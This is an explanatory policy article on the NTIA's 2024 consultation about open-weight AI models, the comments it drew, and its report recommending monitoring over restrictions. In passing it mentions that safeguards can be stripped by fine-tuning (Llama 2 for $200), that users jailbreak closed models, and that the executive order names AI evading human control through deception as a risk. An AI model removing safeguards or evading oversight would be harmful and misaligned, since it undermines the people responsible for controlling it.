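# Fears that the NTIA's 2024 consultation on open-weight AI models foreshadowed a ban

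## What the consultation was and what it asked

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how the government should treat powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. President Biden had ordered the inquiry four months earlier. The request imposed no rules, and NTIA's task afterwards was to write the President a report. Some advocates of open models still read it as a step towards export controls or a ban, and several of the questions do sound that way.

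### Model weights and what release changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. During training, an algorithm adjusts them over many examples until the model behaves as its developer wants. In announcing the consultation, NTIA (2024) pointed out that someone with a copy of the finished weights does not need to train the model from scratch.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through a website or an API, which lets other software send inputs and receive outputs. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. A developer can also choose something in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. Developers who publish the weights may still withhold the training data or the code.

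In *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of its eventual report, NTIA explained that anyone can modify a model once its weights are published. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means further training on new data and takes far less skill and computing power than the original training. People use it to teach a model a language that its developer neglected. They can also use it to remove safeguards, such as trained refusals to help with dangerous requests, and then share the altered model. Closed models are also vulnerable, since users "jailbreak" them with crafted prompts and can fine-tune some of them through an API, but NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

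A developer also cannot take back a release. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a file, but people who already have it can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Because users run a released model on their own or rented machines, its developer cannot see how they use it. This privacy helps hospitals and banks protect confidential data, but it also makes misuse much harder to monitor.

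### Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A later order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In section 4.6, Biden wrote that publicly posted weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the removal of safeguards as an example of the risks.

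He then gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, which ran out on 26 July 2024, to consult the public and to report back with "policy and regulatory recommendations". The Secretary was to work through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, who heads NTIA, and to consult the Secretary of State. Biden also fixed the main topics of the consultation:

- the risks when people fine-tune these models or strip out their safeguards;
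- the benefits for AI innovation and research, including research into AI safety;
- possible "voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" for managing the risks and getting the most from the benefits.

So regulation was on the agenda before NTIA had published a question, and the agency could hardly have left it out.

The section applies to a "dual-use foundation model", which the order defines by five elements:

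- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting parts of the data itself, without people labelling the examples.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

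Biden gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against such uses.

The definition's wording about easy modification matters most for open weights, because anyone can modify them. The definition sets no threshold for computing power. The figure often associated with the order, 10^26 operations used in training, comes from section 4.2, which used it as a provisional trigger for reporting to the government.

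Read strictly, the definition is about dangerous models, but NTIA used the term more loosely. In the request for comment, it wrote that small businesses and universities were already using "these models". In the glossary of its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), it treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while conceding that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities. A developer of an ordinary open-weight model therefore could not safely assume that the inquiry didn't cover their model.

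### What a request for comment can do

A request for comment is a published notice in which an agency asks the public for evidence and views. It changes no law. NTIA's appeared in the notices pages of the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily legal gazette, with the action line "Notice; request for comment". The Office of the Federal Register explains in its tutorial that notices "do not amend the CFR", the Code of Federal Regulations, which holds agencies' standing rules.

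An agency that intends to regulate normally publishes a proposed rule, sometimes after an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking", and both appear in a separate section of the Federal Register. It then takes comments, responds to the major criticisms and issues a final rule. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the agency must identify its legal authority in both the proposed and final rules, and that authority usually comes from an act of Congress. NTIA proposed no rule, and it relied on Biden's instruction to consult and report as its authority.

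Such a consultation can still be relevant to later regulation. The same guide lists presidential directives, requests from other agencies and recommendations from agency staff among the things that lead an agency to start making a rule. A report to the President could well become the first document in that process, but someone with the power to regulate would have to act on it.

NTIA could not itself ban open-weight models. Congress describes it in the U.S. Code as the agency "principally responsible for advising the President on telecommunications and information policies". Opponents of restrictions knew this. The libertarian Reason Foundation, for example, wrote in *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) that NTIA "is not a policymaking body", and then urged it not to recommend restrictions.

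The agency with the relevant power was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which, like the NTIA, is part of the Commerce Department and under its Secretary. The department describes BIS as "a licensing, regulatory, and enforcement agency" in *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. BIS writes and enforces export controls, which require a government licence to send specified goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that a 2018 statute gives the President broad authority over "dual-use" exports, with no expiry date, and requires a process for placing new controls on emerging technologies. In that context, "dual-use" means having both civilian and military applications. Biden's order defines a "dual-use foundation model" differently, but the shared word makes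 the two easy to connect.

On the face of it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had to write a new exception into its export regulations to control openly published weights. Congress defined an export broadly in the U.S. Code's chapter on *Export Control Reform*, to include sending an item abroad "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. But under the export regulations, in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software posted on a public website, with no restrictions on sharing it further, generally falls outside the controls. The regulations already make exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that machines can use to make firearms, so BIS had precedents for adding another. When BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the new control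 on weights applied to certain closed-weight models. The framework was an interim final rule, which an agency issues without proposing it first.

### The questions

NTIA's notice began with the benefits of open foundation models, its name for dual-use models with public weights. It said they "could play a key role in fostering growth among less resourced actors". They might help scientists make medical discoveries, let outside experts scrutinise AI systems, and help smaller companies compete by adapting what large developers had built. NTIA also credited them with helping people resist authoritarian regimes. After three paragraphs on benefits, the notice had one on risks, which listed misuse, weak accountability, sexual images made without consent and mass disinformation. Later, NTIA invited ideas for regulatory models, "either voluntary or mandatory".

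NTIA asked nine numbered questions, with 39 lettered parts. In question 1 it asked what "open" and "widely available" should mean, and whether to set a threshold for wide availability, such as distribution to 10,000 or a million entities. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones (1.b), which would show how much warning the government gets before a closed model's abilities appear in an open one.

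Question 2 is about risks, which NTIA asked commenters to compare with those of closed models (2.d.i) and of other software and information resources (2.d.ii). The risk an open-weight model adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible is called marginal risk. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, was using the phrase during the comment period, according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA seeks feedback on risks and benefits of open weight AI models*. In its report, NTIA added the condition that the risk must go beyond that of the open weights already in circulation, since a restriction can do little about those. Judging risk this way makes a restriction harder to justify. If a search engine or a closed chatbot gives a would-be attacker the same help, that danger, though real, is not a reason to restrict open weights in particular.

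The five parts of question 3 are about benefits. NTIA asked what open weights offer for competition, innovation and research (3.a), how they could make AI safer and more trustworthy (3.b), whether they could advance equity in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice (3.c), and how their spread could support US national security (3.d). It also asked what effect publishing training data and source code as well would have (3.e). Question 4 covers other components of a model, and question 6 covers licences, competition and the lessons of open-source software.

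Questions 5, on technical safeguards, and 7, on governance, contain the passages most likely to alarm a developer of open models:

- 5.b: whether there are effective safeguards "to ensure that model weights do not become available";
- 5.d: whether anyone can "regain control over" weights already in circulation, or at least narrow who gets them and what for;
- 7.a: what measures could "reliably prevent wide availability" of a model's weights, or limit what people do with them;
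- 7.d: what role, if any, the government should take in "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights";
- 7.e: "Should hosting services host models that do not meet certain safety standards?";
- 7.j: whether there are "individuals/entities who should or should not have access to open-weight foundation models".

Some of these are milder in context. Part 5.e, on secure storage against "unintentional distribution", is plainly about leaks and theft, and 5.b may be partly about them too. Part 7.d includes the word "supporting" as well as "restricting". Parts 7.a and 7.j are harder to read as mild. Nobody can choose who has access to weights that anyone can download, so 7.j makes practical sense only if someone first limits the release, and governments use export licensing to decide who may receive a technology.

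In Question 8, on rules that will last, NTIA asked whether the 10^26 figure is a useful long-term threshold (8.b) and whether it should look at models outside the dual-use definition (8.c). In Question 9, it invited any other comments.

### Thirty days to answer

NTIA had begun its public work on 13 December 2023 with an event at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group (NTIA, 2023). Davidson told Axios, in *Biden team wades into open source AI controversy* (2023), that he had been talking to people "who see nuance in the approach as a real possibility". He also said his main concern was present harms, such as bias and poor security, rather than the chance of AI destroying humanity.

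The agency announced the request for comment on 21 February 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called it "an early step toward ensuring safety, security, and trust in these systems", which implies later steps but doesn't indicate what they would be. The Federal Register published the notice on 26 February, and comments closed on 27 March. That gave the public 30 days to comment, the low end of the 30 to 60 days that the Office of the Federal Register describes as usual for a proposed rule.

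The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, had joined other associations in asking for 60 more days to comment, but NTIA refused. The Chamber complained in its comment that companies could therefore offer only "limited feedback" and that the agency risked missing issues or data. The complaint was reasonable, but NTIA also had reason to hurry. It had used 119 of its 270 days before the notice appeared, and an extension to late May would have left it two months to digest the comments, write the report and consult other agencies. It still received 332 comments.

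## Why advocates feared restrictions, and what the comments said

People who feared a crackdown on open weights argued, roughly, that restrictions were coming and that the consultation was the groundwork for them. Their reasons were that Biden's order had singled out open weights for a separate inquiry, that NTIA had then asked the public how to stop weights from spreading, and that another part of the Commerce Department was already discussing export controls on AI models.

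The first two premises are true but are weak evidence of a coming ban. Biden singled out open weights for study, but the reporting duty he placed on developers of the largest models applied to both open and closed models. NTIA asked about preventing wide availability, but the same notice also asked about supporting it. Undecided officials could have written both documents. The third premise matters more because BIS could require export licences and NTIA could not.

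### The export-control signals of 2023

The evidence for the third premise is in a footnote to *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, a letter that 23 organisations and 24 academics sent to Commerce Secretary Raimondo on 25 March 2024, two days before comments closed. The letter cites an October 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, in which the journalist Karen Hao reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Commerce was considering "a new blockade on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs". It also cites remarks that Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary who ran BIS, made that December at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It quotes him as saying of large language models that "we're having those discussions" and that he had a team "working on what's the answer".

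This is decent evidence that BIS was considering controls on models, since Estevez said on the record much the same as Hao's sources had said anonymously. CSET's *Discussion with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez* shows that he was speaking at a live-streamed public event. But neither quotation mentions open weights. Controls could equally have targeted closed models, for example by requiring a licence before a company moved its private weights to a data centre abroad, and the rule that BIS issued in January 2025 did apply to closed weights. Estevez's words also suggest that his team hadn't settled on an answer.

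According to excerpts from the talk in The Export Practitioner (2023), a trade newsletter, Estevez also wanted to recruit technologists who could explain to him "how I can regulate this technology". But when he turned to biotechnology, he described a test he would apply before controlling anything: "Is it widely available or is it really a choke point?" Weights that anyone can already download would do badly on that test, but those of an unreleased model might not.

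BIS was also under pressure from Congress. In 2023 the House select committee on China, chaired by the Republican Mike Gallagher, recommended "expanding BIS's authority over dual-use open-source technology", among other measures, according to the same issue of The Export Practitioner. The signatories didn't cite this recommendation, but it supports their worry better than Hao's article does, because it concerns open-source technology. It also suggests that the committee thought BIS's existing authority fell short, which fits the export regulations' exemption for published technology.

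### Who predicted a ban

Few if any prominent advocates predicted an outright ban. The letter's signatories were warning about export controls, and mostly about how the government would decide on them. They wrote that a chance to comment would be vital "if" BIS proposed such controls, and they asked Raimondo to put any such decision through a process that included the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science as well as national security.

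The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, came closer. It warned that overregulation could threaten the "very existence" of open systems, and quoted a developer who thought people working "from dorm rooms and dining tables" could never comply with a requirement to get a licence before release. R Street described what heavy rules would do but did not say that NTIA was about to propose them. Still, a licensing requirement that hobbyists could not meet would amount to a ban for them, so the fear of heavy rules overlaps with the fear of a ban.

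Anonymous users made blunter predictions. On 24 February 2024, cll7793 (2024) posted the consultation to Lemmy, a discussion site similar to Reddit, and urged people to send "thoughtful, sane, and coherent" comments. The most popular reply, with 63 points, was "Of course they only want to regulate open source models..." Another user answered that NTIA was interested in supporting openness as well as restricting it. A third dismissed that as legal cover for the day "when they close everything down". Nobody in the thread mentioned export controls, Estevez or *The Atlantic*. The critics distrusted regulators in general, and their suspicion would have applied to almost any consultation. The user who had defended NTIA replied that agencies do sometimes decide first and consult afterwards, but that industry also dominates honest consultations when everyone else assumes officials will ignore their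 comments.

People who followed NTIA closely had better evidence of its thinking. On 21 March, six days before the deadline, Davidson (2024), in *National Security and Open Weight Models*, told a Washington think tank audience that his agency had already learned "the importance of focusing on the marginal or differential risks and benefits". He added that it was "not a binary choice" between open and closed, and that a "gradient of openness" might offer more policy options.

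An agency that has decided on a ban has little reason to adopt a test that makes a ban harder to defend. But Davidson did not rule out restrictions, and some points on his gradient are restrictions, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers. He also could not speak for Estevez. The signatories seem to have understood this, since they addressed their letter to Raimondo, who oversaw both men, and listed Estevez first among the officials to receive copies.

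### The civil society letter

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted the letter, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The signatories ranged from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to the National Fair Housing Alliance, and they kept to three points they could all agree on.

They began with the benefits of open models, which they wanted policy to "sustain and expand". Besides the gains for small firms and research that NTIA had listed, they pointed out that outsiders can check an open model for discrimination or privacy violations.

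Second, they argued that policy needs clear evidence of marginal risk. For disinformation, they wanted open models compared with a closed image generator such as DALL-E 3 and with Photoshop. They also asked for better indicators of risk than the computing power used in training.

Finally, they asked for remedies tailored to specific harms, such as enforcing civil rights and unfair trade laws. They conceded that openness "may exacerbate risks" in some situations, but considered broad export controls harmful and possibly unworkable. They compared such controls to those on encryption in early web browsers, which they believed had held back international online commerce. They also said a licensing system would burden small firms most and could interfere with safety testing that depends on open models.

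The signatories added that such controls might be unconstitutional. Their argument draws on two cases about encryption, which the government once controlled tightly as an export. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". A Ninth Circuit panel had gone further in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), treating encryption software as expression and applying the doctrine against prior restraint, which almost never lets the government require permission before someone publishes. If publishing weights is also expression, a rule against posting them without an export licence looks like a prior restraint.

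*Bernstein* is the stronger of the two precedents but the less reliable, because the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, as the signatories noted in their citation. The opinion therefore binds no court. *Junger* stands, but it concerns source code, which programmers write and read to explain methods to each other. People can learn very little by reading the billions of numbers in a file of model weights, and a court might see the file as closer to a machine part than to an essay. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and the signatories described publishing them as scientific speech. The government can restrict even protected speech if its interest is strong enough. The signatories claimed only that courts "may find" that the government had not justified its restriction, which seems about right.

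### 332 comments or 362

NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments, and it repeated that number in its July report. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source software, gives 362 without explaining how or when it counted. Neither organisation has explained the difference. Late filings may account for some of it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, dated its response May 2024, well after the deadline. The 332 figure is safer because it is NTIA's own and has a date.

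Neither total measures public opinion, because the commenters were self-selected. The Open Source Initiative's list of "compelling" responses is narrower still and includes no comment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Center for AI Policy, the two groups whose arguments for limits appear below.

### Comments against restrictions

Most of the companies and advocacy groups on that list opposed restrictions or wanted much better evidence first, though some took stronger positions than others.

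Databricks, which sells data and AI software, took one of the firmest positions. In a passage that NTIA quotes, it argued that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks" and that the government should therefore allow open weights "even at the frontier level", meaning for the most capable models. It wanted regulation to fall on the businesses that deploy AI in risky settings. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models, called restrictions a costly intervention with comparatively little benefit. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with its own interests as an investor in AI companies, told NTIA to be wary of calls to treat open models differently, especially from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition".

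Meta, whose Llama models were among the most widely used open weights, was more measured. It asked for common standards for testing and risk assessment, argued that wide use of American open models serves the national interest, and endorsed marginal risk analysis. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, also applied marginal risk analysis and concluded that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions".

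Like the civil society letter, the Center for Data Innovation (2024) pointed to the encryption debate. It predicted that restrictions would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness without reducing risk. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) commented that smaller models may carry similar risks and that their spread would be much harder to control. If so, a rule aimed only at large open models would leave much of the danger in place.

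NTIA quotes 17 commenters in favour of judging open models by marginal risk. The agreement is real, but that count slightly overstates its breadth. Two of the quotations, which NTIA credits to different commenters, appear word for word in a single filing published by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. The filing's 21 signatories, writing in a personal capacity, include Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. Several signatories had just published a framework for measuring marginal risk, which other commenters then cited.

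The framework has five steps. An assessor specifies the threat, describes current attacks and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how well society could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainty. The researchers applied it to existing studies of seven dangers: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning, non-consensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse material. For the first six, the studies gave no persuasive evidence of added risk. Only the work on child sexual abuse material was complete, and it found an added risk that nobody had dealt with satisfactorily. In two preliminary assessments of their own, the researchers rated the added risk low for automated detection of software flaws, partly because defenders use it too, and "considerable" for non-consensual sexual images.

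Stanford HAI's researchers concluded from this that NTIA had too little evidence for "a decisive recommendation". They wanted the government to fund the missing research, and did not claim that its absence showed the dangers were small. They suggested that even for sexual images, it might be best to intervene downstream of the weights. They also warned that a law making developers liable for what others do with a model would indirectly harm open models, because it would most affect developers who publish weights and so have the least control over use.

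### OpenAI, Anthropic and the same rules for everyone

OpenAI did not ask for limits on its open competitors, though it had the most obvious commercial reason to want them. OpenAI (2024) wrote that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both" open releases and products that give access without the weights. It proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risks and reduce any high risk before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It thought developers of cheaper models should not be expected to make such assessments, because the cost could take up much of a small developer's budget.

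Applying the same rules to open and closed models would still have restricted open ones more. OpenAI argued that a developer planning an open release should test what a malicious user could do by modifying the model, and acknowledged that such users can often remove its safeguards. Its own policy was to withhold any model whose risk it could not reduce to "medium". A closed developer could meet that standard with monitoring and filters, which an open developer may not be able to rely on. OpenAI gave the example of a group of state-backed hackers whom it had cut off from GPT-4 with Microsoft's help. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the model on their own machines. OpenAI suggested strengthening society's defences before any open release of a dangerous model, for instance by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access.

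Anthropic, another developer of closed models, later took a similar position. According to SiliconANGLE, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called for safety testing of all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. In the same statement, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, he wrote that open weights "do potentially present a higher risk", partly because developers cannot withdraw them. This is a company's account of its own past, so it is weaker evidence about 2024 than OpenAI's filing.

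### The case for limits

Some commenters did want the government to stop certain releases. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended improving forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Future Society, another policy group, suggested risk categories that included "unacceptable-risk", although it also feared that overly strict rules would concentrate the market.

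The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies the risk of losing control of advanced AI, gave the fullest argument. It pointed out that nobody can undo a release, and that nobody can reliably establish what a model can do, even after training, because users keep finding ways to get more out of it through better prompts, added tools or fine-tuning. A developer may therefore publish a model that passes every test, and users may discover a dangerous ability in it a year later, when it is too late to restrict access.

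NTIA quotes an example from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Less than a month after researchers released Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The Center used the example to show how quickly others can change a model, and argued that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final".

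MIRI did not think the models of 2024 could cause a catastrophe, and it saw outside research as a reason to make them more open. It wanted to set a precedent for later systems that developers release weights only if they can be confident that doing so will cause no significant harm. It proposed that the government support supervised access to more powerful models for researchers.

MIRI and the Stanford and Princeton researchers both thought that the science of measuring these risks was immature, but they disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof in the meantime. The researchers wanted substantial evidence of harm before the government imposed substantive requirements on developers, while MIRI wanted evidence of safety before developers released powerful models. MIRI also wrote that confidence that a model lacks a given ability is "not currently feasible", so its standard would work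 as a moratorium on releasing powerful models until the science improved. Under the researchers' standard, the required evidence might arrive only after an irreversible release.

MIRI's view of computing thresholds would also have worried developers of open models. It estimated that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months, so regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years and cover many more developers.

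### How far open models trailed closed ones

Commenters disagreed widely about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and so about how much warning the government would get. The Center for AI Policy estimated the lag at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open image generators, said the lag was shrinking, since an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but Meta's Llama 2 had taken only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. MIRI compared GPT-3.5 with Mixtral 8x7B and estimated a lag of roughly two years.

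Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting. MIRI dated GPT-3.5 to March 2022, while Stability AI's estimate of eight months holds only if the count begins around the launch of ChatGPT that November. Meta told NTIA that no general estimate was possible. EleutherAI also thought the lag hard to predict, because open models depend on funding that "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". Withers (2024), writing for the Center for a New American Security in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, expected that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the lag.

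## What NTIA recommended in July 2024

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, four days after Biden's deadline. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, to monitor whether they became more dangerous, and to be ready to restrict some of them if they did.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA compared three approaches. Under the first, the government would restrict the weights of some or all dual-use models. It could ban their wide distribution, control their export, license the firms that receive them, or require developers to widen access in stages while checking for problems. Restrictions might keep dangerous tools, such as certain models trained on biological data, away from people who would misuse them, and might stop rival countries from building on American models.

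NTIA gave more space to the drawbacks of restrictions. It said they would make it harder for outsiders to examine advanced AI and would slow research, including safety research. Investment and talent might move to more permissive countries, and if developers there published comparable weights, the risks would remain whatever the United States did. NTIA also noted that people make AI-generated child sexual abuse material with models far smaller than those in Biden's definition, so a rule for large models would miss a harm that already exists. It expected narrow restrictions to do less harm than broad ones, and it mentioned the First Amendment argument without taking a position on it.

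The second approach was to monitor both open and closed models and build the capacity to respond. This would give the government time to hire experts and let it target specific risks while the public kept the benefits of open weights. But monitoring costs money, and reporting duties would burden small companies most and could expose trade secrets. NTIA warned that monitoring done badly could waste public funds without reducing the risks much.

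The third approach was to accept openness or promote it, for example through subsidies or government purchasing. This would burden developers least and help small businesses and academics. But it would also leave the government less able to understand new risks. If someone released a model that created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use the model.

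NTIA chose monitoring. From the New World's *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, which supports open weights, called listing three approaches and taking the middle one "classic agency report style". But NTIA drew on all three, since it also suggested subsidies for open models and kept restrictions in reserve.

### "At this time"

NTIA found the evidence insufficient to determine either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that "restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It therefore recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of model weights "at this time".

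The finding about the future is almost self-evident, since nothing known in 2024 could have shown that no later model would ever need restricting. The policy followed from the finding about the present, because developers were already free to publish weights and anyone who wanted to change that had to justify it. This put the burden of proof roughly where the Stanford and Princeton researchers had wanted it, whereas MIRI had proposed putting it on developers.

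NTIA thought AI was changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether open models added more risk than benefit overall, so it did not find that they were safe.

NTIA also argued that a ban would make this uncertainty harder to resolve. If the government prohibited the release of some or all dual-use weights, researchers, regulators, civil society and companies would have fewer chances to learn about the technology, and so less evidence to judge whether the ban was right. This argument is persuasive for models much like those already in circulation, but weaker for a model with a new and dangerous ability. NTIA conceded that, without better research and monitoring, evidence for restrictions "might arise only after" someone had developed or released such a model. Researchers can also study a model without its public release. NTIA itself suggested giving them structured access, meaning access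 on set conditions, where a model might pose a risk but too little was known.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA recommended a three-step monitoring scheme but admitted that the government could not yet effectively monitor or respond to many of the risks.

NTIA recommended that the government first collect evidence through its own research, support for outside research, and audits. It was especially interested in audits of closed models more capable than the best open ones, because such models indicate what open models may do later. It wanted the government to encourage such audits and, "where appropriate and where authority exists", to require them. It also wanted officials to define which dual-use models should undergo testing before their developers release the weights.

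For each risk, including unlikely ones, the government would keep a file listing indicators to watch, a threshold for each, and possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to act on the outside world, or social, such as how widely people had adopted a system.

In the second step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA warned against relying on a model's size or training compute alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B has too few parameters to meet the definition in Biden's order, but on several benchmarks it outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B, which does meet it. The agency listed ten factors to consider, including the training data, the range of tasks a model can perform and the number of people who use it.

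The third step was to act if the marginal risks came to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. Elsewhere NTIA wrote "sufficiently outweigh", which sounds like a lower bar, and it quantified neither threshold. The government could act without restricting weights. NTIA thought that in many cases the government could reduce risk most effectively further downstream, for instance through better email filters against phishing or controls on physical materials.

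In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) summed this up as "Monitoring, But Not Mandating Restrictions" and left out the compulsory audits. Davidson was more open about them in the Axios interview *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024). He described the approach as "monitor, but not mandate" and hoped that companies would share information voluntarily, but added, "It may ultimately be that we need to have requirements in place." A developer could therefore have avoided restrictions on release but still faced compulsory testing or disclosure.

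### The policymaking runway

NTIA used the phrase "policymaking runway" for the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones. During that period, officials can study the capability while the companies whose models have it still control access. Restrictions work best before that period ends, because nobody can recall published weights.

Commenters' estimates of the lag ranged from six months to about two years. The government took nine months to get from Biden's order to NTIA's report, and the report was only advisory. If the lag was six months, open developers would have caught up before a consultation of that length ended.

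The runway is also hard to measure. Meta had released Llama 3.1 a week before the report, and according to CSET it reportedly performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on various benchmarks. GPT-4 was then 16 months old and the first Claude 3.5 model only about a month old, so the estimated runway depends on which of them Llama 3.1 is compared with.

Acting within the runway also means predicting what an open model will do from tests of a closed one. Tests run with safeguards on could understate the danger, because users can remove the safeguards from an open model. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta conducts limited safety testing of Llama 3.1* criticizes Meta because, as far as the group could tell, the company had tested for catastrophic risks only on the version with safeguards. Researchers had already removed the safeguards from the earlier Llama 2 for $200.

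### The restrictions in reserve

NTIA wanted the government to keep the ability to restrict access to certain classes of model. It described several ways of doing so:

- banning a model's public distribution altogether, including access through an API;
- letting the public use a model only through a hosted service, while the weights stay private;
- requiring a licence before release;
- setting guidelines for who may have which capabilities, and in what form;
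- requiring hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, or to offer them only in selected cases.

These closely match the questions that had looked most alarming in February, such as 7.e on hosting services and 7.j on who should have access. NTIA had not dropped those ideas, but it wrote that such restrictions would place "substantial burdens" on open models and "should require significant evidence of risk". It also thought the restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones.

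NTIA's report mentioned export controls twice, first as a possible form of restriction and then as a source of legal authority. NTIA suggested that the government might be able to impose restrictions under existing statutes "such as the Export Administration Act", or that Congress could pass a new law. It said it had not considered legal authority in detail, and its example reflects this, since Congress had repealed most of that act in 2018 and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act. NTIA also did not explain how BIS would get round its own exemption for published technology. People who feared export controls could fairly say that NTIA had left the possibility open, but the report did not set out a detailed legal route to them.

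### The decision table

In an appendix, NTIA showed how an agency might use indicators to choose a response. Its example is the risk that AI models increase the number of people who could make a weapon. One indicator is how much training a person would still need with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to none. The other is how tightly the law controls the supply of materials.

If evaluators find that someone with a specialised master's degree could succeed using a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the table lists two options, restricting access to specific classes of models or to specific materials. If the person would need a doctorate, it lists only the restriction on materials. If a master's degree is enough but the supplier is heavily regulated, it lists no action.

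NTIA offered the table as an illustration of the process and said it was not suggesting particular thresholds or measures. The responsible agency "may or may not" recommend what a cell contains. Restricting models appears in 11 of the 16 cells, which would alarm a reader who took the table for policy, but in nine of those 11 it is one of two or three alternatives. The option also covers closed models, so the table is not specific to open weights. The table omits a model's benefits, although NTIA wanted officials to weigh them when setting thresholds.

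The commentator at From the New World liked that the table showed that making a weapon takes more than information, but wondered whether heavily restricting information was better than changing the supply chain.

### A rebuttal or a plan

Supporters of open models were mostly pleased. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, called the report "forward-thinking", and Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, stressed that the evidence did not justify restrictions. The Open Technology Institute approved of the focus on marginal risk, according to New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). Mozilla, which had helped draft the civil society letter in March, welcomed the advice to take "no current action". Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* also quoted the finding that restrictions might one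 day be appropriate.

Venzke (2024), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, rejected the idea in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* that the agency had merely chosen to "wait and see". He valued its call to invest in monitoring and wanted the government to regulate harmful uses of AI in the meantime.

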